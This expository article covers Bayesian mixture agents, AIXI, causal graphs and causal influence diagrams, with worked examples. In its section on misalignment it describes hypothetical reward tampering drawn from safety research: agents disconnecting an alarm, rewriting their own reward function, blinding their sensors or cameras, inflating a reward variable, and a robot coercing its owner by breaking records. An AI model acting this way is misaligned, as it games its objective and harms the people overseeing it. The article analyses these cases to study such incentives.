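# Bayesian agents that are uncertain about their environment and its causal structure

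## How an agent holds several possible environments at once

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis about its world, revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. When the agent does not know how the world will respond to its actions, each hypothesis is a whole environment, meaning a complete account of what would follow from any course of action. The agent can keep all of these environments, average their predictions, weighting each by the environment's probability, and plan using the average. This average is called a *Bayes mixture*, and it has been the basis of a mathematical theory of general-purpose learning agents since about 2000.

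AI safety researchers have also used the theory. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) combined mixtures with causal graphs (diagrams of what causes what) to find where an agent's interests differ from its designer's. They replaced that report a year later with one on reward tampering, but its treatment of uncertain agents remains a concise introduction to the subject.

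### Histories, environments and the mixture

At each step, the agent acts and the environment returns a *percept*, usually an observation together with a numerical reward. The *history* is the full record of actions and percepts so far. A *policy* is a rule that picks the next action based on the history. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible percept after any history and action. This rule can be complex and can depend on the entire history, so an action taken now may change the percepts a thousand steps later.

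The *model class* is the set of environments to which the agent gives some probability. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, takes the class to be finite or countable and gives every environment ν in it a positive weight w(ν), with the weights adding up to one. These weights are the agent's prior. After a history h they have become the posterior, w(ν | h). The mixture, written ξ, predicts the percept e that will follow an action a by averaging over the class:

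ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) × ν(e | h, a)

When the percept arrives, the agent multiplies each weight by a ratio:

new weight of ν = old weight of ν × ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a)

An environment gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the average did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. If it ruled the percept out, its weight drops to zero and stays there. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter write this update as a single line in a Bayesian agent's loop, and in principle the agent does all its learning in that line. The update does not count the agent's own choice of action as evidence, so the agent learns nothing about a button by pressing it until a percept comes back.

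A mixture of environments is itself an environment, since it gives a probability for each percept after any history and action. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) proves this. Any method for planning in a known environment therefore also works on the mixture. A plan made this way takes future learning into account, because the mixture's predictions about later steps depend on what the agent observes in earlier ones.

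What remains is to rank policies. The *value* of a policy in an environment is the total reward, or more generally the utility, that an agent following it can expect there. Hutter shows that the value of a policy π under the mixture is just the weighted sum of its values in the separate environments:

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν)

The *Bayes-optimal policy* is the one that makes this sum as large as possible.

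### Two buttons

Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons at each step. Button B always gives a reward of 0.6. Button A gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and the agent has two hypotheses about how often it gives 1. The probability is 0.8 in the good environment and 0.2 in the poor one. The agent initially considers the two environments equally likely.

On the first press, A has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is worse than B. If the agent presses A and it pays, the weight of the good environment rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8. The next press of A then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is better than B. If A does not pay, the weight of the good environment falls to 0.2, the expected payoff of A drops to 0.32, and the agent should go back to B.

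Testing A is worthwhile only if the agent has enough steps left to use the result. Over two steps, testing A yields an expected 0.5 on the first and then, with equal probability, 0.68 or 0.6 on the second, for an expected total of 1.14, while pressing B twice yields 1.2. Over ten steps, an agent that tests A once and then commits to whichever button looks better can expect 0.5 + 9 × 0.64 = 6.26, against 6.0 for pressing B throughout. The test gives up 0.1 on the first step and adds 0.04 to the expected yield of each later step, so testing has the higher expected total when there are at least four steps in all.

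The same figures come out environment by environment, as the weighted sum requires:

| Policy over ten steps | Good environment | Poor environment | Value under the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press B every time | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Press A every time | 8.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Test A once, then commit | 7.64 | 4.88 | 6.26 |
| Best policy for an agent told the environment | 8.00 | 6.00 | 7.00 |

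An agent that doesn't know its environment can do better than testing once and committing, because that policy ignores everything learned after the first press. The Bayes-optimal policy, found by working backwards from the last step, is to press A until its failures outnumber its successes, or equal them with three or fewer presses left, and then switch to B for good. Its value is about 6.46, roughly 0.54 less than the 7.00 available to an agent that is told which environment it is in. Hutter proves that the uninformed agent can never do better on average than the informed one, because the best value under a mixture is at most the weighted sum of the best values in its component environments.

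In the literature on agents, an *incentive* is a gain in the agent's own expected utility from influencing or learning something. The agent here has an incentive to learn about A only because it is uncertain about its environment. If the two hypotheses were replaced with a single environment in which A pays with probability 0.5 on every press, regardless of past results, the prediction for the first press would be the same. But an agent certain of this environment would never press A, whether it had ten steps or ten thousand, because no result would change its prediction for the next press. Under the mixture, one success makes another more likely (the chance of two in a row is 0.34, compared with 0.25 in the single environment), and this link between presses makes the test worthwhile.

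The calculation includes no separate term for curiosity or novelty. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case in the same way. Actions that are likely to reduce useful uncertainty have high long-run reward, and the agent stops exploring once it is sure enough of its environment. By contrast, some learning algorithms add an exploration bonus to the reward, which can keep rewarding the agent for novel or noisy observations that are of no use to it.

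### AIXI and the simplicity prior

Using only two hypotheses keeps the arithmetic easy, but a real agent would seldom have grounds to rule out all others. In 2000, Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an idealised agent whose model class contains every computable environment, meaning roughly every environment that a computer program could simulate. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives the standard definition of AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment, so AIXI works like the button-pressing agent but with far more hypotheses.

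The agent cannot give so many environments equal weight, so it needs another principle for setting the prior. Hutter uses Occam's razor to make an environment's weight proportional to 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's therefore starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. Evidence can make up the difference quickly. In the button example, each success on A multiplies the odds of the good environment by four, so five more successes than failures would offset a ten-bit difference in program length.

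Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is optimal only in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. In any particular environment, some other agent may well do better. AIXI is also incomputable, so engineers can only approximate it.

The value of this optimality is open to dispute. Program length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal machine that runs the programs. For pure prediction this hardly matters, since changing the machine alters the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an agent that acts has no such guarantee, and that some machines yield a prior under which AIXI never experiments. Hutter had earlier proved that the Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no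 other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in one. Leike and Hutter found that every policy is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this property doesn't distinguish AIXI from other policies.

This problem arises because the agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of those actions, but in general not the rewards of the actions it doesn't take. For example, an agent that only ever presses B makes perfect forecasts from the first step, but it will always give even odds to the two hypotheses about A. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that AIXI may therefore never converge to acting optimally under a bad prior, and suggests added exploration as a remedy.

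All of this assumes that the true environment is in the class. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) observes that Bayesian agents typically function well only when it is, while Everitt and Hutter usually leave open whether it is. If the true environment is missing, the update still runs and the weights still add up to one, but they no longer measure the chance that a hypothesis is true, because every hypothesis is false. If button A really pays half the time and the agent keeps pressing it, the agent's odds on the good environment are four to the power of successes minus failures. Since successes and failures are equally likely, that difference wanders without settling, and the agent keeps swinging between near-certainty that A is good and near-certainty that it is poor, however much data it collects.

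AIXI has this problem too, even though its class is very large. AIXI is incomputable and its class contains only computable environments, so the class excludes any world that contains AIXI or another agent like it. Genewein and colleagues list this among the theory's main shortcomings, and mention a recent extension to agents that can reason about worlds containing themselves and similar agents.

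### Seeing and doing

An environment gives the probability of a percept after an *action*, which differs from the probability of one event given that another has been observed. Causal graphs make this difference precise. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, and no path of arrows returns to its starting node.

Everitt and Hutter explain the idea with a burglar alarm, an example that they adapt from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A burglar can set off the alarm, and so can a small earthquake. The alarm in turn prompts a call from the security company. The graph has arrows from burglar to alarm, from earthquake to alarm and from alarm to call, and it lets the joint probability of all four variables split into one factor per variable, each conditional only on that variable's direct causes:

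P(burglar) × P(earthquake) × P(alarm | burglar, earthquake) × P(call | alarm)

Suppose a burglar comes on 1% of nights and an earthquake on 2%, independently, and the alarm rings exactly when at least one of them happens. It then rings on 2.98% of nights. Hearing the alarm is evidence for both causes, so someone who hears it should raise the probability of a burglar from 1% to 0.01 / 0.0298, or about 34%, and the probability of an earthquake from 2% to about 67%.

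Now suppose the same person switches the alarm on by hand. The chance of a burglar is still 1%. The *do-operator*, written do(alarm = on), represents this kind of *intervention*, in which something from outside sets a variable and cuts the arrows that lead into it. In the formula, the factor for the alarm disappears, and "on" replaces "alarm" wherever it appears as a cause. The factors for burglar and earthquake don't change. The alarm still has its usual effects downstream. The security company calls just as it would after a break-in, because it can't tell what set off the alarm.

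An agent that confused the two would plan badly. Given these numbers, there has been no burglar on any night when the alarm stays silent, so an agent that treated its own actions as observations would conclude that it could prevent burglaries by disconnecting the alarm. An agent that reasons with do(alarm = off) sees that the chance of a burglar remains at 1%. Everitt and Hutter therefore define the value of a policy as the expected utility given do(π), where the agent's actions are set by the policy and not treated as evidence of something else. For the same reason, the update rule for mixtures does not count the agent's choice of action as evidence.

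The do-operator has meaning only relative to a graph, so an agent that uses it needs beliefs about which arrows exist and how each effect depends on its causes. Where the agent lacks that knowledge, Everitt and Hutter add a node to the graph to represent the unknown rule.

### When the agent's gain is not the designer's

Suppose the owner of the house wants no burglaries, and rewards an automated caretaker with one point for every night the alarm stays silent. The caretaker can expect 0.9702 points a night if it leaves the alarm alone, and the full point if it disconnects it. It therefore has an incentive, worth about 0.03 points a night, to disconnect the alarm, although the owner would gain nothing and lose a working alarm. The incentive depends on what the caretaker believes. If no environment in its model class allows for disconnecting the alarm, it has no such incentive, even if doing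 so would in fact be easy.

*Misalignment* is the gap between the utility that the agent pursues and the utility that its designer wants. To measure it, Everitt and Hutter rescale both utilities to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. They then average the size of the difference between them over the histories that the agent's actual policy would produce in the true environment. The designer cares about the state of the world, but the agent has access only to its history, so they compare the agent's utility with an estimate of the designer's utility based on that history.

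On this definition, a disagreement counts towards misalignment only if the agent's behaviour leads to it. If a caretaker never touches the wire, it is no more misaligned for scoring a cut wire higher than its owner does. An incentive depends on the agent's mixture, but misalignment depends on the true environment, which the agent does not know and the designer may not fully know.

Everitt and Hutter use the measure to show that the designer's expected utility is at least the utility the agent achieves by its own standard, minus the misalignment. The actual utility can be much higher than this lower bound. An agent with badly chosen goals and little ability may still do useful work, and in their view most AI systems of 2018 were of this kind. They expected the gap between the bound and the actual utility to shrink as agents became better at achieving their goals.

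## Drawing the unknown environment as part of a causal graph

In the burglar alarm example, the alarm rings exactly when there is a burglar, an earthquake or both. Someone who has just moved into the house may know that burglars and earthquakes can set it off but not know the exact rule. For example, the sensor might ignore small tremors. In an appendix to their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter extend the usual causal graph notation to show this uncertainty, then use the extended notation to draw a mixture of environments.

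### An unknown rule becomes a node

Any causal graph can also take the form of a list of *structural equations*, one for each variable. An equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another. For the alarm:

Alarm = f(Burglar, Earthquake, noise)

Everitt and Hutter draw observed variables with a solid outline and unobserved ones with a dashed outline. They use dashed arrows for causal relationships that the agent does not fully know. The newcomer hears the alarm and takes the call, so those two nodes are solid, while the burglar and earthquake nodes are dashed. The arrows from burglar and earthquake to alarm are also dashed, because the newcomer doesn't know f.

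To remove the dashed arrows, Everitt and Hutter add f to the graph as an unobserved node, called a *function node*, with an arrow into the alarm. The alarm now has three causes (burglar, earthquake and f), and the rule for combining them is known: apply f, whatever it is, to the other two. Uncertainty about the arrows becomes uncertainty about the value of a hidden node, which Bayes' rule can handle.

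Suppose the newcomer considers two rules equally likely. Under the first, the alarm rings for both burglars and earthquakes. Under the second, it rings only for burglars, who come on 1% of nights. One night the radio reports an earthquake and the alarm rings. Given the earthquake, the alarm was certain to ring under the first rule and had a probability of 0.01 of ringing under the second, so the newcomer's probability for the first rule rises from 0.5 to 0.5 / 0.505, or about 99%.

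Everitt and Hutter draw the arrows from burglar and earthquake to the alarm, though it may seem more natural to draw them into f, since they are its inputs. If the arrows went into f, the node would have to represent the current state of its inputs as well as the rule, which becomes unmanageable when the same rule applies many times. Keeping the rule separate lets one function node have arrows into both Monday's alarm and Tuesday's, so what the newcomer learns about the rule on Monday carries over to Tuesday.

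### One node for the whole environment

An agent that acts over many steps may be unsure of nearly every rule of its environment. Everitt and Hutter use the example of a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which each state depends only on the previous state and the agent's latest action, and each reward depends only on the current state and action. The agent may not know how states follow one another or how they produce rewards.

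Everitt and Hutter merge these rules into a single unobserved node, µ, instead of drawing a function node for each one. The value of µ is an entire environment. Its possible values are the members ν of the model class, with the weights w(ν) as their prior. The mixture is therefore an ordinary causal graph with one extra node. That node has an arrow into every variable whose causes are uncertain and into every *root node*, meaning a node with no other causes in the graph. The initial state is a root node, and it needs the arrow because the agent may also be unsure which state the environment starts in.

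All these arrows clutter the graph, so Everitt and Hutter usually leave µ out and keep the dashed arrows as shorthand. A dashed arrow means that µ is still part of the graph, though undrawn, and has arrows into other parts of it as well.

### The link between rewards that the shorthand hides

Suppose a delivery robot earns a point whenever a depot's scanner registers its parcel. It visits the north depot, then the south depot, and always knows where it is. In the shorthand graph, each reward has arrows only from the state and action of its own step. The graph therefore seems to imply that, once the robot knows the states and actions, the first reward can't help it predict the second.

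The standard test for this is *d-separation*, which checks whether information can pass along any path between two nodes. Knowing the middle node blocks a path through a chain of causes or a common cause. A path through a common effect, where two arrows meet, is blocked until the agent learns the effect or something downstream of it. So a burglar and an earthquake are independent until the agent learns that the alarm has rung. Under the original rule, learning of an earthquake after the alarm lowers the chance of a burglar from 34% back to 1%.

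In the shorthand graph, every path between the two rewards runs through a state or action that the robot knows, so the rewards appear to be d-separated. In the full graph, µ is a common cause of both, and the robot does not observe it. Everitt and Hutter prove the dependence by writing out the prediction. Let k stand for everything the robot knows just before the second reward, namely s₀, a₁, s₁, r₁, a₂ and s₂. Then

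P(r₂ | k) = Σ P(r₂, µ = ν | k)

= Σ P(r₂ | µ = ν, k) × P(µ = ν | k)

= Σ ν(r₂ | s₂, a₂) × P(µ = ν | k)

with each sum running over the environments in the class. The last step uses the Markov assumption. Within a given environment, only the current state and action matter to the second reward, so r₁ drops out of the first factor. It remains in the second factor, which is the robot's belief about which environment it is in.

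Suppose both depots use the same make of scanner, which registers 90% of parcels in one environment and 30% in the other, and the robot assigns each environment probability 0.5. Before any delivery, it expects a point from the south depot with probability 0.6. If the north depot gives it a point, the probability of the 90% environment rises to 0.75, and the forecast for the south depot rises to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. If the north depot gives no point, the probability of the 90% environment falls to 0.125 and the forecast to 0.375. A robot that already knew the environment would forecast 0.9 or 0.3 regardless of what happened at the north depot. The same dependence through the unknown environment made button A worth testing in the two-button example.

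### Choosing a policy and seeing its results

The robot updates its belief about µ when it sees a reward, but not when it picks a policy, because do(π) affects only variables downstream of the policy. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule that a variable not downstream of the decision has the same probability under every policy. The robot therefore gives the scanners the same even odds whether it is considering a trip north or a day in the garage. Read literally, the rule about root nodes would also add an arrow from µ to the policy, but do(π) would cut it.

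An agent could instead treat its own choice as evidence. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, compare the two approaches in a graph where a hidden state s influences both the action a and the percept e. Causal decision theory predicts the percept with Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s), and evidential decision theory with Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s | a). In one of their examples, a person decides whether to pet a kitten, knowing that a certain parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. Suppose 10% of people have the parasite, and 80% of them would pet the kitten, compared with 20% of everyone else. An evidential reasoner who considers petting the kitten puts the chance of infection at 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%, and may decide against it. A causal reasoner leaves the chance at 10%, since petting a kitten doesn't infect anyone.

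In that model, even a causal agent learns something from its past actions, because the hidden state helped cause them. With a mixture of environments, it learns nothing from its actions alone, because the environments don't assign probabilities to actions.

Percepts change the agent's belief, but the agent cannot plan for them to shift its belief in a chosen direction. If the robot goes north, its weight on the reliable scanners has a 0.6 chance of rising to 0.75 and a 0.4 chance of falling to 0.125, which averages to the 0.5 it started with. If it stays in the garage, the weight remains exactly 0.5. The robot's policy affects how much it can expect to learn, but not its expected belief. Everitt and Hutter later rely on this property when they design agents that learn their reward functions.

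### Why the authors merge nodes

A graph of a realistic agent has too many nodes to take in at once, so it helps to leave some out. When only probabilities matter, the usual way to remove a variable is to average over it. Everitt and Hutter explain why this fails for causal graphs by adding a neighbour who also phones when the alarm rings.

Suppose someone averages out the alarm to focus on the two calls. Even with burglars and earthquakes held fixed, the calls tend to occur together, because the alarm sometimes fails and then neither comes. The graph therefore needs a link between the calls, although neither causes the other. An arrow from the company's call to the neighbour's would imply that getting the company to phone would make the neighbour phone too.

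Everitt and Hutter instead merge the alarm with the earthquake into one node, whose value is a pair. The new node inherits all the causes and all the effects of the old ones, so the burglar has an arrow into it and it has arrows into both calls. Its probability is

P(alarm, earthquake | burglar) = P(earthquake) × P(alarm | burglar, earthquake)

(Everitt and Hutter omit the earthquake from the last factor, apparently by mistake.) Every remaining arrow is still causal, and conclusions from the simpler graph do not depend on the details inside the merged node.

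µ belongs in the graph for the same reason, even though the agent averages over it to make forecasts. If the robot forges the first scan itself, its forecast for the south depot should stay at 0.6, because the forged point doesn't depend on the quality of the scanners. A graph without µ would need an arrow from the first reward to the second to account for the rise to 0.75 after a genuine point. With that arrow, a forged point would wrongly raise the forecast to 0.75 too.

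### Rules that the agent can change

Function nodes also let a graph show that an action can change a rule. An arrow has to end at a node, so the graph cannot show an action changing a rule that exists only as an arrow. If the alarm's rule is a node, with one copy for each night, an arrow from the caretaker's action on Monday to Tuesday's rule can show the caretaker rewiring the sensor.

Everitt and Hutter use this mainly for reward functions. In their simplest setup, a human writes a reward function before launching the agent, and the function turns each observation into a reward. The agent's action is meant to influence the state of the world, but the graph has further arrows from the action to the observation, the reward function and the reward itself. The equation for the reward function at step t is

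R(t) = C(R(t−1))

where C is a *corruption function* that depends on the current state and action. Normally C leaves the reward function as it was, but some actions in some states may alter it. The agent's policy can be a node too, with an equation of the same form, since an agent that runs on a physical computer may end up modifying itself.

The agent's actions cannot change the environment node µ, which represents the environment the agent is in. Each hypothesis about the environment specifies how every changeable rule responds to the agent's actions. For example, the robot may be able to reprogram its scanner in one environment but not in another.

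### Questioning each node

With the graph drawn, Everitt and Hutter go through it node by node, looking for places where the agent's interests could part from the designer's. If a node stands for a function, they ask whether someone could have specified it wrongly or whether something could mislead it, and whether the agent or anything else could modify it. If the node is a signal or a state, they ask whether it could be misleading and whether anything could tamper with it. Applied to the preprogrammed reward function, the questions turn up cases like these, all hypothetical except the boat race:

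| Node | Wrong or misleading | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | In the game CoastRunners, an agent goes in circles collecting points instead of winning the boat race | An agent writes its own software update, which always gives the maximum reward |
| Observation | A vacuum robot, rewarded for seeing no dirt, points its sensors at the clean part of the room | A surveillance agent, rewarded for low crime, blacks out its cameras |
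| Reward signal | A badly specified reward function gives points for the wrong thing | A program that manages computers finds the variable in memory that holds its reward, and raises it |

If a person hands out the rewards directly, that person takes the place of the reward function, and the same questions apply. Everitt and Hutter imagine a household robot that holds its owner's vinyl records hostage, breaking one whenever it receives less than the maximum reward. The reward channel is intact, but the owner gives a high reward in a bad situation, which counts as a misspecified reward function in this setup.

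The method depends on the graph being right. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that it assumes objective time steps and objective channels for actions and observations, and that errors could arise if the agent defined these differently from its designer. The questions also help identify what could go wrong, but not whether the agent would gain from it. Everitt and Hutter had to prove separate theorems to establish that. One shows that for an agent that maximises its reward signal, any history with full reward at every step is optimal, even if tampering produced it.

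### The move to influence diagrams

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) say in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that they changed the notation because of the need for separate theorems. A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph that marks which nodes are the agent's decisions and which are the utilities it tries to maximise. These marks make it possible to rule out many incentives just by following the arrows.

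Everitt and colleagues treat uncertainty in almost the same way. Where a rule is unknown, they add an unobserved node Θ as a further cause of the affected variable, with a prior P(θ) and a definite rule for each value θ. Arrows into a decision are now *information links*, which show what the agent can see when it decides. No link runs from Θ to any decision, because the agent doesn't know Θ. The agent needs its past observations to learn about Θ, so each decision has links from everything the agent observed earlier.

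*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021; first posted in 2019), which replaced the 2018 report, splits the hidden node in two. One node covers how states follow one another and the other covers the reward function. This restricts what the agent can believe, because two nodes with no arrow between them and no common cause are independent. With a single µ, a robot could also expect faulty scanners and icy roads to occur together.

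They then leave out the node for state transitions to keep the diagrams simple, and say that it can always be added back. Doing so adds conditions, which they give in footnotes. Some of their results about what an agent could gain by influencing its reward function hold only if that node has no causal link to the reward function and shares no cause with it. Otherwise the reward function could carry information about how the world works, and the agent might have a reason to influence it to learn more.

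The diagram keeps the node for the reward function, with a copy for each time step. In a small grid example, an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Two settings, each +1 or −1, determine the rewards for diamonds and rocks. They are initially wrong, so rocks earn points. The agent can flip a setting by walking onto its tile, and visiting the user's tile corrects both. An agent that maximises its observed reward sets both to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. The diagram shows this possibility as a path from the agent's action through the next reward function to the reward.

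The graphical test for such a goal requires the node to lie on a directed path from a decision to a utility. The reward function lies on such a path, but an unknown environment does not, because no arrow leads into it from the agent's actions. The agent may still gain by *learning* which environment it is in. Learning the value of a node can help only if the node is d-connected to a utility downstream of the decision, given the decision and what the agent already sees. An unknown environment that affects the rewards meets this condition. For the two-button agent, if its choice of policy counts as a single decision, being told the environment raised expected utility by about 0.54.

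Both tests can rule out an incentive, but neither can prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one variable may influence another. For instance, if the implemented reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the path through it remains in the diagram, but the agent gains nothing by tampering. *Understanding Agent Incentives* also lists as limitations that the tests require knowing the diagram in advance and that incentives often depend as much on the agent's beliefs as on the facts.

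A hidden node can represent some of an agent's uncertainty about the graph's structure. If one of the rules the node stands for ignores an input, the agent can be unsure whether the arrow from that input has any effect. But the node cannot represent uncertainty about which way an arrow points, because the graph would need arrows in both directions and would then contain a cycle.

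## An agent that does not know which variable causes which

Ortega (2011), in *Bayesian Causal Induction*, imagines a box with a green light and a red light. A hidden mechanism makes the lights tend to match, and a switch lets the agent leave the green light alone or force it on or off. The agent doesn't know whether the green light affects the red light or the red light affects the green.

X is the green light and Y is the red light, and each is 1 when on and 0 when off. Suppose that when no one intervenes, each light is on half the time and the two agree with probability 0.9 (Ortega uses 0.75). The box draws a fresh pair at every step. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to each of two graphs, X→Y and Y→X.

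The agent cannot learn which hypothesis is true just by watching the box. Under X→Y, the chance that both lights are on is the chance that X = 1 times the chance that Y = 1 given X = 1, or 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Under Y→X, it is the chance that Y = 1 times the chance that X = 1 given Y = 1, which is also 0.45. The other three combinations match in the same way, so every observation multiplies both weights by the same factor, and the agent's belief in each hypothesis is still 0.5 after a million steps.

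### Forcing the green light

When the agent sets X = 1 with the switch, it cuts any arrow into X. Under X→Y there was no such arrow, so Y still follows X and comes on with probability 0.9. Under Y→X the cut removes the only link between the lights, and Y comes on with probability 0.5, as it would have anyway. The mixture's forecast is

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

This time the result changes the agent's belief in X→Y. If Y comes on, the belief rises to 0.45 / 0.7, or about 0.64. If Y stays off, it falls to 0.05 / 0.3, or about 0.17. Y staying off moves the belief further because it has only a one in ten chance of happening if X→Y is true.

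Now suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 on each step when the red light (Y) is on, and a penalty of 0.3 each time it forces X. Forcing X raises the expected reward from Y by 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, which is less than the penalty. An agent that mistook the correlation for a causal effect would estimate the gain as 0.4, because Y is on 90% of the time when X is on and 50% of the time overall. Forcing X increases the agent's expected net reward on a single step only if its belief in X→Y is above 0.75. One success leaves the belief below that threshold, but two in a row raise it to 0.76.

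As with the two buttons, an agent with enough steps left can benefit from giving up some immediate reward to gain information. Working backwards from the last step shows that, at even odds, the agent should start forcing X only if at least nine steps remain. With eight or fewer, it should leave the switch alone, and it will learn nothing about the wiring.

### Why one graph cannot hold both hypotheses

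A single function node cannot represent both the possibility that X causes Y and the possibility that Y causes X. The agent would need two, with X = f(Y, noise) and Y = g(X, noise). Under each hypothesis, one of the functions does not depend on the other variable, so neither hypothesis contains a loop. But a graph that allows both hypotheses does contain a loop, because it has arrows from X to Y and from Y to X.

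The ban on cycles ensures that multiplying each variable's probability given its causes yields a proper joint distribution. If each light were a cause of the other, the product would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for both on, 0.81 for both off and 0.01 for each mismatch. These add up to 1.64, so they cannot be the probabilities of the four outcomes.

The agent therefore has to keep the graphs apart, work out the effect of the intervention in each one, and average the results:

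P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(G) × P(y | do(x), G)

with the sum running over the graphs G. It can't average first and intervene afterwards. The two graphs give the same joint distribution, so their average is that distribution again, which contains nothing about direction.

Ortega draws this as a *probability tree*. Each branch from the root is a hypothesis, and the branches below it assign values to the variables in causal order, with X before Y under one hypothesis and Y before X under the other. Forcing X to a value changes the tree at every point where X gets its value. *Active learning of causal probability trees* (2022) uses the same construction for larger problems, with one branch from the root for each candidate graph.

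Each graph determines what percepts the agent should expect after each action, so each graph defines an environment, and a mixture over graphs is an ordinary mixture over environments. An agent that cares only about the results of its own actions can merge the two lights into one percept node, with arrows from the action and from µ. That graph has no cycle, because the value of µ now specifies the direction of the wiring.

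### When time order settles the direction

If the agent knows that the green light always settles before the red one, it can rule out Y→X, since effects don't precede their causes. This inference depends on when the events happen rather than when the agent learns of them because, as Ortega points out, an agent may learn the value of an effect before that of its cause.

Time order also helps when influence runs both ways. If today's green light affects tomorrow's red light and today's red light affects tomorrow's green light, every arrow runs from one day to the next, so no path returns to its start. A single graph can then represent every hypothesis, with a function node for each uncertain rule. This fails if the time steps are too long. If the lights influence each other within a second but the agent checks the box only once a day, it sees both change at once and again needs two graphs.

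Knowing the order removes the problem of drawing the graph, but it may leave the agent's decision unchanged. Suppose X comes first, and the agent gives even odds to X→Y and to a hidden power supply that drives both lights. Forcing X doesn't affect the power supply, so under that hypothesis Y comes on with probability 0.5. The agent's forecast for Y is again 0.7, and forcing X for a single step is still a bad bet.

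### Learning a graph from data

So far the agent has known the 0.9. Usually it must learn the strength of each link along with the graph. Bayes' rule then gives a graph G, after data D, a posterior proportional to

P(G) × P(D | G), where P(D | G) = ∫ P(D | θ, G) × P(θ | G) dθ

Here θ stands for the unknown probabilities in the graph. P(D | G) is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the data averaged over the agent's prior beliefs about θ.

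The averaging penalises graphs with unnecessary arrows. Suppose the agent compares X→Y with a graph that has no arrow, and knows that each light is on half the time. With no arrow, the lights agree half the time. With the arrow, the agent considers every rate of agreement between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the lights agree in nine steps out of ten, the data favour the arrow by about 9 to 1. If they agree in five out of ten, the data favour the empty graph by 2.7 to 1. X→Y with a rate of exactly one half would fit just as well, but most of the rates it allows fit badly and lower its average. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, express the same trade-off by writing the log of the marginal likelihood as accuracy minus complexity, where complexity measures how far the data have moved the agent's beliefs from its prior.

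Between X→Y and Y→X, the marginal likelihood normally has nothing to choose. Statisticians call such graphs *Markov equivalent*. Two graphs over the same variables are equivalent if they connect the same pairs and have the same meeting points, where two causes with no arrow between them share an effect. With three variables, X→Z→Y, X←Z←Y and X←Z→Y are all equivalent. In each of them X and Y are correlated until the agent learns Z, and independent afterwards. The burglar alarm shows the opposite pattern, since its two causes become dependent only once someone hears it, so a patient observer with enough data can work out that both arrows point into the alarm. (This assumes that no hidden common cause is at work and that no two influences happen to cancel out.)

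Equivalent graphs get equal marginal likelihoods only if the agent's priors for θ match. Herlau (2022), in *Probability trees and the value of a single intervention*, makes them match by putting a single prior on the joint table of X and Y, without reference to direction. Putting a separate uniform prior on each probability in each graph does not make them match. For example, if both lights are on in two of four steps, only the red light is on in one, and neither is on in one, these priors lead the agent to favour Y→X by 9 to 8. Herlau admits that the assumption behind the joint prior is "not innocent", since other researchers do infer direction from observations alone, for instance by assuming that the causal mechanism has limited randomness. Whether they are right in a particular case depends on whether their assumption holds.

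Under Herlau's prior, watching the lights cannot tell the agent which way the arrow points, but it makes a later experiment more informative. An agent that has never seen the lights does not know how strongly they are linked. If it forces X on and Y comes on, it learns nothing about direction, because both graphs gave that result a probability of 0.5. Suppose the agent first watches for 20 steps and sees the lights agree in 18 of them, evenly split between on and off. With the prior Herlau uses in simulations, forcing X on and seeing Y come on then raises its belief in X→Y to 0.61, close to the 0.64 for an agent that knows the exact strength of the link.

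Herlau also gives a formula for how much an agent should expect to learn from an intervention. In simulations with two variables of eight values each, an agent that always chose the intervention with the highest expected gain collected about twice as much evidence for the true direction as one that chose at random. This rule selects interventions only for the information they provide, so it would still have the agent force the green light with eight steps left and a penalty of 0.3.

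Whether what the agent learns about one pair of variables applies to another pair depends on its assumptions. Ortega connects a second device, with a green spinner and a red one, to the box. If the agent assumes that the same colour is the cause in both devices, what it learns from the lights about which colour is the cause also applies to the spinners, even before it has touched them. If it allows all four combinations of causal directions and treats the two directions as independent, it learns nothing about the spinners from the lights. Ortega leaves open where an agent should get such assumptions.

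### Too many graphs to list

Two variables allow three acyclic graphs, counting the one with no arrow. Three variables allow 25, five allow 29,281, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. No agent can compute a marginal likelihood for every graph on ten variables, so in practice it has to work with a sample of graphs.

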